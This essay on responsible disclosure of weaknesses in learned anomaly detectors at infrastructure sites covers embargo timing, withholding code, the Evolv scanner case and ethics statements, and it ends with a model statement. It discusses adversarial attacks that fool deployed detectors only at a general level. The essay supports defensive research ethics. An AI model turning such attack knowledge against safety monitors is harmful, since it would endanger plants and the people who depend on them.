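Greg (2026) drew the opposite practical conclusion in an April post to an open-source security mailing list. Greg argued that AI had sped up reports more than repairs, so dropping embargoes would only interrupt the people doing the repairs and slow them down. The gap between reporting and repair may be wider for infrastructure, where someone still has to go to a pumping station and fit a gauge.

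In the worked example, AI could easily raise the monthly chance of an attack while the weakness is secret from 1% to 2%. That alone would cut the break-even delay from 34 months to 18. But AI also helps attackers turn a published paper into a working attack. If the chance after publication also doubles, from 5% to 10%, the break-even delay returns to about 34 months, but the total risks rise to about 50% with publication and 38% with silence.

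AI makes each month that an operator goes unprotected more dangerous, with or without an embargo, so the operator should put its fallback in place sooner. This isn't automatically a reason to publish weaknesses in learned detectors earlier, but it does weaken the case for any embargo that the operator isn't using to protect itself.

### What should end an embargo if no patch will come?

An embargo on an ordinary software bug usually ends when a patch is released or a deadline passes. Project Zero also publishes if a supplier says it won't release a patch. This is reasonable when the supplier thinks the bug is harmless, but it would be a poor rule for learned detectors. An operator might say that no complete fix exists and that it needs four months to install a second gauge, and publishing at once would punish it for answering honestly.

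It is better to wait until the operator has tested some protection that limits the harm, even if the detector is still weak. The Korean case met this condition when the researchers published, because KARI's detector was already offline.

The finder should also set a publication date, since an operator could otherwise prepare for years. Ninety days is a reasonable default because most operators should be able to turn old alarm limits back on within that time, even if permanent protection has to wait for a shutdown. No official body has set such a rule specifically for learned detectors, but the following would be consistent with the main norms.

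| Situation | When to publish |
|---|---|
| The operator has tested its protection | At 90 days, or sooner if the operator agrees |
| Permanent protection needs a shutdown | After the shutdown, if the operator has given a date and has temporary protection until then |
| The operator decides to accept the risk | At 90 days, after the finder has told a coordinator |
| Nobody replies | At 90 days, after the finder has tried a coordinator |
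| Attackers are using the weakness | Within days, after an urgent warning to every operator the finder or coordinator can reach |
| Somebody else publishes the weakness | At once, beginning with advice on protection |

If the finder doesn't know who uses the method, the 90 days can start when the model authors and a coordinator receive the report. An early public notice like Project Zero's might bring unknown operators forward. Willis calls such a notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", but for a learned detector it is closer to a blueprint, because standard attacks are already public and attackers can try them once they know the method. The coordinator should therefore contact operators privately before any public notice.

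A few cases may justify waiting longer than any of these periods. Cranor and colleagues accept that researchers should sometimes withhold results until someone has mitigated the problem. One such case could be a detector that is the only safeguard against an explosion at a plant with no usable fallback. The finder should then ask a coordinator to review the embargo every few months, so that the operator doesn't decide alone whether to keep waiting.

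## How much detail should be published?

How much detail to publish is a separate question from when to publish. A finder can warn only that a type of detector is weak, or can release code that lets almost anyone fool it. The table separates five kinds of information because each helps different people.

| What the finder publishes | What an attacker gains | What others gain |
|---|---|---|
| The type of detector that is weak | A reason to look for the weakness | Other operators learn that they may have the same problem |
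| The attack method | An expert is spared the work of inventing it | Reviewers can judge the result, and defenders can study countermeasures |
| Working code | Less skilled people can carry out the attack | Operators can test their own detectors, and reviewers can find mistakes |
| The trained model or its data | A copy to practise on | Reviewers can repeat the experiment exactly, but other operators gain little because their models differ |
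| The operator's name | A target | The public can ask the operator questions, but other operators gain almost nothing |

### When the name is the most sensitive detail

Republishing an attack that anybody can look up tells attackers little, and the operator's name may be the only new information they get. Tariq and colleagues used two well-known attacks, so the code they released probably mattered less than their statement that KARI had the detector in service. But naming KARI probably did little harm either, because the detector was already offline and its designers had announced the plan to use it in 2019.

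A finder who has tested a waterworks' detector will often have no good reason to name the waterworks publicly. Other waterworks need to know which method is weak, but not who uses it.

If the utility's name is left out, readers can't check that the detector was in service, and residents won't know to ask their water company what it did about the report. The finder can give the name in confidence to the conference's reviewers or a coordinator, and refer in print to "a European water utility". Once the utility has protection in place, there is less reason to keep its name from residents.

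It is harder to keep an operator anonymous in a small sector. Few countries, for example, have more than one space agency. Readers may also be able to identify the operator from the acknowledgements or the authors' employers. In these cases, the finder should assume that attackers will work out the name, and hold back other details until the operator is protected.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

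Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, suggest comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers little if they would have found the same thing themselves or couldn't use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of skill Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

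Each kind of detail helps different people. A new insight helps strong researchers who were close to finding it themselves. Code mainly helps weaker researchers, because an expert could write it after reading the paper. A trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own. For infrastructure, the obstacle is more often data than money. Few outsiders have a plant's sensor records, so an attacker could use a released model as a substitute.

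Publishing a weakness helps defenders only if a remedy exists and they can spread it. Both are usually true of ordinary software. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with master-key locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The researcher knew of no simple and complete remedy except giving up master keys, which meant changing locks building by building.

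They tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this happens more often than with software vulnerabilities. Their questions apply directly to attacks on an AI model, but their conclusion doesn't, because they were mainly thinking of people who use AI to do harm, such as criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Like the locks, a learned detector needs separate work at each plant, but an operator can sometimes limit the harm quickly, as with ordinary software.

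Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another team would soon publish the same result. In their view, researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. But the framework covers only security, so a finder might still publish a result that helps attackers slightly if it is valuable enough to science.

### How has the argument fared since 2020?

Later work supports this argument's premises better than its conclusion. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) agree that a flaw in a model can be prohibitively expensive to fix, because the model may have to be retrained. But they recommend releasing demonstration code where appropriate. They argue that criminals will find the time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are busy with other work.

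It is also hard to show that attackers make much use of this research. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found little evidence of sophisticated attacks on models outside the laboratory. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why the company should prioritise such attacks when many more common ones already got through. In a 2020 contest, the winning team got its malware past every detector with a simple, known technique. If real attackers have easier options, publishing a sophisticated attack does less harm than Shevlane and Dafoe feared. But Apruzzese and colleagues admit that investigators lack good ways to recognise these attacks, so some may have gone unnoticed.

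AI tools now help attackers turn a paper into a working attack, so more people can exploit a published method than in 2020. This weakens the case for publishing the full method while withholding only the code.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is plausible, but none of these researchers tested it by measuring whether publishing an attack led to more attacks.

### Reasons to publish more

The best reason to publish is to reach operators that the finder can't identify. Naming the method and describing how it fails may be enough to make an operator investigate, but the operator will need the code or a specialist to test its own detector.

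Publication also lets other people check the finding. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences against altered inputs that leading conferences had accepted. Its attacks got around every one, at least in part. The designers had all released their code or supplied it on request. In one case, the published test results looked odd, and the code showed that the designers' test attack lacked a standard step, a mistake that would have been much harder to find without the code.

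Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only half came with source code. They suspect that researchers withhold code partly because they fear criticism. They propose a "just culture", in which people expect mistakes and learn from them instead of blaming whoever made them. Their example is DeepSec, a testing platform whose published evaluation turned out to be flawed. Other researchers could find some of the flaws because its creators had released the code.

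Lent and colleagues found a similar problem in research on the security of language models. Of the 80 peer-reviewed papers they sampled, 36% were "functionally closed-source", which seems to cover papers with empty repositories or broken links as well as those with no code. None of the 80 reported coordinated disclosure. Some researchers may have warned a supplier without mentioning it, and many of the papers were about older, freely available models. Still, agreements with the organisations at risk don't seem to explain the missing code.

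Reviewers often need details that would hardly help an attacker. In the Korean case, the researchers released their attack code but not the alarm counts, which would have settled most doubts about the result. A finder can publish false-alarm and missed-anomaly rates but withhold the exact alarm threshold, which an attacker might use to avoid setting off the alarm.

The prospect of publication can also push an operator to act, because customers and regulators would learn about the problem, but few of them would read the code.

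### Reasons to publish less

Repairs to infrastructure are slow, but attackers can use a paper on the day it appears. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities were being exploited within a day of disclosure. They use this figure to argue that defenders need more help, including code. But when a plant can't install a second gauge until its spring shutdown, the figure is a reason to delay publishing the code.

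The possible harm is also greater, since a weakness in a pump monitor could leave a town without water, while one in a spam filter mostly lets through spam. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that higher stakes increase both the benefits and the harms of publication. This makes it more important to weigh them correctly, but doesn't by itself favour secrecy.

Few defenders can use the most technical details. A small waterworks probably employs nobody who could run attack code against its own model, and the people who could may all work for the supplier, a national coordinator or a few universities. Sending the code privately to those people would provide most of its defensive value. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest this kind of limited sharing, as well as publishing defensive tools and advice before the riskier material. However, privately shared code can leak, and a finder may overlook a capable defender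 outside these groups.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate, for example to protect personal data or avoid showing attackers an entire working system. They ask researchers who withhold material to describe the model clearly enough for a reader to rebuild it. This advice is risky for a detector in service, because an attacker could also rebuild the model and prepare the attack on it, as the researchers in the Korean case did with their stand-in.

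Their other suggestion, to repeat the test on similar public data, is safer. A finder could train the same type of detector on a public dataset and release the data, model and code for that version. Reviewers could then check the attack in full, and the paper would give only summary results for the operator's own detector.

### What changes when a detector is in service?

Tramèr and colleagues explained why they published all their attack code. They had told the designers of all 13 defences beforehand, and the designers of 12 replied and confirmed the results. They did not believe any system in service relied on these defences. They conceded that somebody might use their methods against another system, but considered this unavoidable. In their view, publishing the code clearly helped researchers designing better defences more than it helped attackers.

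This reasoning is convincing for defences that nobody uses. Publication even protects future users, because operators can learn that a defence fails before they rely on it. But it is hard to be sure that nobody uses a defence, and Tramèr and colleagues didn't explain how they had checked.

Once a detector is in service, warning its designers is no longer enough, because the operator and the people it serves bear the risk. Publishing the details is as useful to research as before, but it could now harm people who had no part in that research. Misuse is also harder to call unavoidable, because the finder knows which system is at risk and can leave out details that would endanger it.

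One reasonable division is this:

| Situation | Publish | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The finder used public data and found no sign that anyone uses the detector | Method, results and code | Usually nothing |
| The detector is in service, and the operator has tested its protection | Method, results, and code for a version trained on public data | The operator's data, the installed model and usually the operator's name |
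| The detector is in service and still unprotected when the embargo ends | The type of detector, how badly it fails and how to limit the harm | Code, any new part of the method and the operator's name |

Most research on attacks probably belongs in the first row. Only about 20% of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed considered a real system, so researchers could release much more code without endangering any known operator.

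### Evolv's weapons scanners

Suppliers can also cite security as a reason to withhold test results that would hurt their sales. Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells AI scanners that look for weapons as people walk through them. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), more than 800 schools had them. The scanners reportedly missed weapons without anyone altering the sensor data, so these failures were not adversarial attacks on the model. But a supplier of plant monitors could easily make the same argument for secrecy as Evolv.

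In a blog post, Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, defended the lack of detail in the company's marketing. The Thaiger's *AI weapon scanner fails in school knife attack, raising security concerns* paraphrases him as saying that the company had to balance educating people against the risk of giving out information that could be used for harm.

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) had tested the scanners. The Intercept (2023) reports that NCS4's confidential report recorded that the scanners missed knives and a handgun, and that Evolv released a different version to the public. IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, obtained the documents. Its *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* alleges that Evolv paid for the tests, set the criteria and edited the report through at least 14 drafts. IPVM also publicly examined the unredacted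 report and shared its research with the BBC.

According to MyJoyOnline's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*, Evolv's scanner missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs. That is about ten misses, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The testers said Evolv should tell potential customers.

The school board in Utica, New York, bought the scanners in March 2022. That October, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. When officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. The superintendent later told the BBC that the system "truly, truly does not find knives".

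It is unclear whether Utica had seen the full test results before buying. According to The Intercept, news of the altered report came out in December 2022, after the stabbing. Baltimore's schools had more warning. Government Technology reports that they signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract in 2024, while the FTC was investigating Evolv's marketing. They may have decided that the scanners were still worth having for guns, but they at least had the chance to ask about knives.

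In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of deceptive advertising. A judge signed an agreed order on 5 December. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results without reliable evidence. It also lets some schools that signed up between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel their contracts. Going by the reported dates, neither Utica nor Baltimore would qualify to cancel.

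One commissioner, Holyoak (2024), supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and told the BBC that the FTC had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness". The order stops Evolv from claiming more than its evidence supports, but doesn't require it to publish its test results.

Evolv's security argument has some merit. Carrying out an attack on a model takes skill, but anyone with a knife can take advantage of the news that a scanner misses knives. Schools can use that news too, by searching bags or keeping their metal detectors. They need to know how often the scanner misses each kind of weapon, but the exact circumstances in which it fails don't need to be public. Evolv could have published those rates and given buyers the details in confidence, and a supplier of plant monitors could do the same.

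### A flaw that nobody can fix

Publishing a weakness in a device would sometimes do more harm than good, but the people who depend on the device may still have a right to know. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) presents a hypothetical case of this dilemma. Researchers find a weakness in a wireless medical implant that extends a patient's life by ten years. The manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can update the software, but new patients are still receiving the implant.

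To keep the problem simple, Kohno and colleagues assume that no attacker will ever use the weakness and that publishing it would teach other researchers nothing. Telling only doctors wouldn't work because the news would leak, so the researchers must tell everyone or no one.

A consequentialist judges an action by its results. Frightened patients might have the implant removed and lose those ten years, or keep it and worry about an attack that will never come. Publication has no benefit to offset this harm, so the researchers should stay silent.

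A duty-based view starts from what people owe each other. On this view, the researchers must publish even if most patients would rather not know, because patients have a right to make informed decisions about their own bodies.

Kohno and colleagues don't argue for either answer. They stress that real researchers would have more options, such as letting the US Food and Drug Administration decide or working with doctors on a warning that wouldn't alarm patients unnecessarily.

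Someone who finds a weakness in a water company's detector can warn the company privately, and an attack is possible, so even a consequentialist has a good reason to tell the company. But the company might overreact and switch off a detector that catches most faults. The finder's report should therefore explain what the detector still does well.

A private warning doesn't fully answer the duty-based argument, because residents also depend on the detector and nobody asked for their consent. If they have a right to know, it covers the safeguard's weakness and what the company is doing about it, and they don't need attack code to understand either. Kohno and colleagues add that if publication led to more attacks, a duty-based analysis would also have to consider the victims' rights.

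A consequentialist and a duty-based thinker could therefore agree to keep the code private while the plant is unprotected. They might still disagree about whether to tell residents anything if the only likely result was that people stopped trusting safe water.

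## What should the ethics statement in the paper say?

A paper's ethics statement explains how the researchers handled possible harm. For a paper about a detector in service, it should state who was at risk, whom the researchers warned and when, and why they thought it right to publish. The Korean paper's statement covers only some of this, but in 2022 none of the four leading security conferences required every paper to discuss ethics.

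### From botnets to the Linux kernel

Around 2009, security researchers disagreed about whether it was ethical to infiltrate botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. According to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026), that debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012. The report adapts older rules for medical research to computing and has four principles.

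| Principle | Meaning | Example for a waterworks' detector |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Get informed consent and protect vulnerable people | Nobody can ask every resident, but researchers can ask the utility |
| Beneficence | Weigh harms against benefits and keep data confidential | Compare the value of a warning to other utilities with the help it gives attackers |
| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly | One town should not bear all the risk so that others can learn |
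| Respect for law and public interest | Obey the law | Don't test live equipment without permission |

Security conferences were slow to mention the Menlo Report in their rules. Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers, the documents in which conferences tell authors what to submit. The calls were from USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. The first mention of ethics was one sentence in the 2013 USENIX Security call, and no call mentioned the Menlo Report until 2022.

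By then the "hypocrite commits" affair had embarrassed the field. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had submitted deliberately flawed code changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to see whether they could get vulnerabilities into an open-source project. They had not asked the kernel's developers for consent or realised that they were experimenting on people. The IEEE symposium accepted their paper for 2021, but they withdrew it after the developers objected.

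Someone testing a detector could make the same mistake. Sending false alarms to a live control room tests the engineers who respond as well as the model, even if the research plan covers only the model.

In 2022, the IEEE symposium and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members examine it, question the authors and make a recommendation, and the conference's chairs decide. Nine of the 20 people whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned the Linux affair as a reason for the growing attention to ethics, though one thought it had only sped up a change that had already begun.

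These committees are limited because they normally see only the papers that reviewers flag, and they see them only after the researchers have done the experiment. A reviewer who is concentrating on the mathematics may not notice that a real plant is at risk.

### Why university review boards often stay out

Many universities have a review board that approves research on human subjects. A board may reasonably decide that a study of pressure readings involves no humans. Even in the Linux case, the university's board decided that the study was not human-subjects research.

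Boards also tend to lack expertise in security. Their members come from many disciplines, and few know how an attacker would use a published weakness. USENIX tells authors in its 2025 guidelines, which Cranor and colleagues quote, that boards are not expected to understand security research well. Researchers in industry and in many countries outside the United States may have no board to ask.

Readers learn very little about the risk to a waterworks from a sentence such as "our review board exempted this study". ACM CCS similarly describes a board's approval as "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" in its 2026 instructions. Researchers should still consult a board if they interview control-room staff or test how staff respond. An engineer from another utility would probably be a better adviser on the risk to the plant.

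### How many papers discuss ethics?

For *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the same four conferences published in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers.

| What the paper contains | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any discussion of ethics | 315 | 27% |
| A separate ethics section | 270 | 23% |
| A mention of disclosing vulnerabilities | 257 | 22% |
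| Harms weighed against benefits | 159 | 14% |
| The Menlo Report by name | 36 | 3% |

Most of the papers that didn't discuss ethics contained proofs, system designs or similar work and reported no specific vulnerability, so the 27% is less alarming than it looks. Papers that studied people were much more likely to discuss ethics. Of 116 such papers, 102 did (88%), while the totals imply that only 213 of the other 1,038 did (21%). Reviewers have long expected an ethics discussion in studies of people, which is probably part of the reason authors include one.

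The disclosure figure is harder to interpret because Sri Ramulu and colleagues don't report how many papers found a weakness in a system that people used. The 257 could be nearly all of those papers or only half.

Only about half of the papers that discussed ethics weighed harms against benefits. Listing who was notified is easier than arguing that publication is worth the remaining risk. Yet many of the researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed described ethics as weighing harms against benefits. They may have left this out of their papers for lack of space, or they may be unusually thoughtful, since they had all agreed to be interviewed about ethics. A statement that omits the weighing therefore doesn't prove that its authors thought little about the risks, though reviewers mostly have to judge what the authors wrote.

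### What happened when statements became compulsory?

USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to require an ethics discussion in every paper, starting with its 2025 meeting. Authors could put it in the main text or on an extra page. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first of that year's two cycles, mainly because they had no ethics section.

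USENIX's 2026 rules were stricter and required a separate appendix with an analysis of everyone the research might affect, unless the authors justified another approach. Authors had to attest that they believed both their research and their plans for it were ethical. The chairs could reject a paper without review for an inadequate statement or an incorrectly titled appendix.

One conference chair told Hantke and colleagues that the rule should cover everyone because the papers with the worst problems come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) also suggests that lack of awareness may explain why security papers often treat ethics inadequately. More than half of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that writing the section helped them reflect, and one had thought about ethics more than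 for any other conference.

But another chair said that almost everyone they had talked to hated the rule. Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or using a language model to write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complex password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords. Some of the people Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed also worried about "boilerplate".

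These interviews can't show how common such mere compliance is, and neither study measured whether compulsory statements were better than voluntary ones. Hantke and colleagues still recommend a compulsory section, with a short checklist for low-risk papers. One of them, Ben Stock, co-chaired USENIX Security 2026 and so helped run the policy they were assessing.

In its call for the 2027 conference, USENIX dropped the requirement for an ethics statement and instead "strongly encouraged" authors to include one. It expects established kinds of research to need only limited analysis. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper, and the chairs can still reject one on ethical grounds.

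### Conferences outside security

The 2026 rule at ACM CCS is probably the best fit for research on learned detectors. It requires an ethics section only if a paper raises ethical concerns, but it lists "real-world vulnerability analysis" among them. The section must cover the balance of risks and benefits and the steps the authors took to limit harm. A paper on attacking a waterworks' detector would clearly need an ethics section, while a proof about an imaginary detector would not. The rule's weakness is that it relies on authors to recognise ethical concerns in their own work.

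Many papers on anomaly detectors are never presented at a security conference. The three detectors that Tariq and colleagues attacked came from papers at KDD, AAAI and ICDM, which are conferences on data mining and artificial intelligence. Their own paper appeared at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. The two studies above covered none of these four conferences.

Cranor and colleagues observed in 2024 that ethics requirements were more common in some areas of computing than in others. Their machine learning example is from the 2023 code of ethics of NeurIPS, a leading conference in that field. Under the passage they quote, authors should use their institution's review process if their research involves human participants, so it would not apply to someone who alters recorded pressure readings. The security rules they quote, by contrast, deal directly with vulnerabilities.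 The IEEE symposium's 2025 rule, for instance, required authors to describe in detail what they had done or would do about any vulnerability they had found.

Machine-learning conferences do address ethics. NeurIPS has a checklist for authors, and several security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted similar checklists at their own conferences. But a checklist helps with a vulnerable detector only if it includes questions about disclosure. Authors should therefore follow the ACM CCS rule wherever they submit, because the risk to a waterworks is the same whichever conference accepts the paper.

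### Did the Korean procedure resolve "any ethical concerns"?

Tariq and colleagues begin their ethics statement by saying that the study raises only one significant ethical issue, presenting the vulnerabilities of a deployed system. After recounting the private warning and the shutdown, they end by saying they believe that following this procedure "resolves any ethical concerns regarding this matter".

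Four questions in the USENIX guidelines for 2026 make a useful test, though it would be unfair to blame researchers in 2022 for not answering them.

| Question | In the statement | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whom could the research affect? | The detector's authors and KARI's developers | Other users of the public code, and people who rely on the satellite |
| What harm could follow? | Exposing weaknesses in a deployed system | What an attacker could achieve, and the risk of working without the detector |
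| What did the researchers do about it? | Warned the authors, who reproduced the attack and looked for defences | Dates, and any precautions with the attack code |
| Why go ahead and publish? | The procedure resolves any concerns | The benefits, the remaining risk and a reason for naming KARI |

Even the paper's own introduction gives reason to doubt the claim that there was only one issue. There, the researchers say they degraded "deployed systems in the power plant and aerospace industries", but the ethics statement mentions no power plant. This is probably loose wording. MSCRED's designers had used power-plant data, but those data were private, so the researchers tested the detector only on synthetic data. But if a power plant did use the detector, readers can't tell whether anyone warned the plant.

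The researchers also report that their attacks worked just as well on an intrusion detector for Controller Area Networks, which link the electronic parts of a car. They don't say whether any carmaker used that detector or whether they told anyone about the result. If nobody used it, they could have said so in one sentence.

The account of the shutdown is incomplete even apart from the missing dates, because "for the time being" could mean a week or a year. Readers would need to know how KARI was monitoring the satellite without the detector and what would have to happen before the detector was turned back on.

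KARI's use of the detector was one of the researchers' reasons for testing it. That helps explain why they mention KARI, but not why they thought it was safe to do so. Naming KARI probably did little harm. Sri Ramulu and colleagues describe another paper whose authors left out the brands of vulnerable devices, citing ethical concerns. A brief explanation of this kind would have been enough in the Korean paper too.

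The most surprising omission is that the researchers helped design the detector. Anonymous review may explain this omission in the submitted version, but not in the published one. USENIX, for example, tells authors to disclose relevant affiliations and interests in the final version. CIKM is a different conference, but this is a sensible practice anywhere. Readers shouldn't have to infer the connection from a citation of the detector's paper as "Tariq et al."

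The procedure dealt with the most urgent concern, the risk to KARI itself, so publication was probably justified. But the procedure did not address other concerns, such as the release of the attack code or the risk to anyone else who had installed the detector. Even a good procedure usually leaves some risk, and the authors still have to explain why they consider that risk acceptable.

The researchers deserve some credit for reporting a private warning and its result when many authors wrote nothing about ethics. A few more sentences would have fixed most of the problems.

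### What a sufficient statement contains

Reidsma, van der Ham and Continella proposed in 2023 that review boards adopt a set of self-assessment questions about vulnerability disclosure. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues' summary of these guidelines, researchers should consider whether to do the study at all, whether attackers might exploit a public disclosure, and what unintended harm could follow. They should also weigh the risks against the benefits and reduce the risk to those affected.

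Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh on stakeholder-based ethics analysis make two further points. Authors should describe the harms they have not prevented as well as those they have, and they should justify the decision to publish separately from the decision to do the research. For example, it may be safe to test a copy of a detector in a laboratory but dangerous to publish the result while the plant is unprotected.

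For a weakness in a learned detector, these recommendations and the gaps in the Korean statement suggest the following contents:

- **Ties:** any part the authors had in designing the detector, and any links to its operator, supplier or competitors
- **Testing:** whether they used recorded data, a copy or the live system, and who gave permission
- **People at risk:** the operator, those who depend on it, and other users of the same method
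- **Warnings:** whom they told, on what dates, and how each party responded
- **Protection:** what the operator had in place at publication, and what could still go wrong
- **Details:** what they released or withheld, and why they did or didn't name the operator
- **Decision:** why the benefits of publishing outweigh the remaining risk

If the authors did not warn someone, they should say why. Cranor and colleagues recommend this when disclosure is inappropriate or might cause more harm. "We tested only public data and found no sign that anyone uses this detector" may be a complete explanation if the authors looked for signs of use.

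A very candid statement can create a risk. If the authors write that the utility's second gauge won't arrive until April, an attacker will know when to strike if the utility can be identified. The authors should give such details to the conference's ethics committee in confidence and print a more general version. If even that version would endanger the plant, they should consider delaying the paper.

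Authors should also adapt the statement to their own case. In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but did not require them to follow the guidelines exactly. The example below is for an invented water utility that built its own detector from a published method, so changing only the dates would not make it fit another paper.

### A model statement

> **Ethical considerations.** We studied a detector that a European water utility built to monitor its pumps. One of us advised the utility on the detector's design in 2024. The utility gave us recorded data and written permission to test a copy of the detector. It did not fund the study, and we never altered readings on live equipment. An attacker who exploited the weakness we found could hide a pump fault and interrupt the water supply. We reported it to the utility on 2 March 2026, and its engineers reproduced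 the missed alarms on 20 March. By 28 May they had turned fixed pressure limits back on and tested a second gauge on a separate line. These measures catch large pressure changes, but an attacker might still hide a slow leak until the next weekly inspection. Other utilities may use the same method, so on 9 March we told its authors and the national cybersecurity centre about the weakness, without naming the utility. The centre warned the users it could identify, but there may be others. We are publishing because those users cannot protect themselves from a weakness they don't know about. The paper could also help an attacker, who would first need access to a plant's sensor data. We think the benefit outweighs this risk now that the utility has tested its protection. We are releasing code for a version of the detector trained on public data, but withholding the utility's name, data and alarm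 thresholds, which would help an attacker more than they would help other utilities. Our university's review board decided that the study was outside its remit because it had no human participants. An engineer from another utility, who had no part in the research, reviewed our publication plan.

If the utility had never replied, the authors would need to list each attempt to contact it and explain what the national centre did next. They could not claim that the pumps were protected, so they would need another justification for publishing and should keep the code private.
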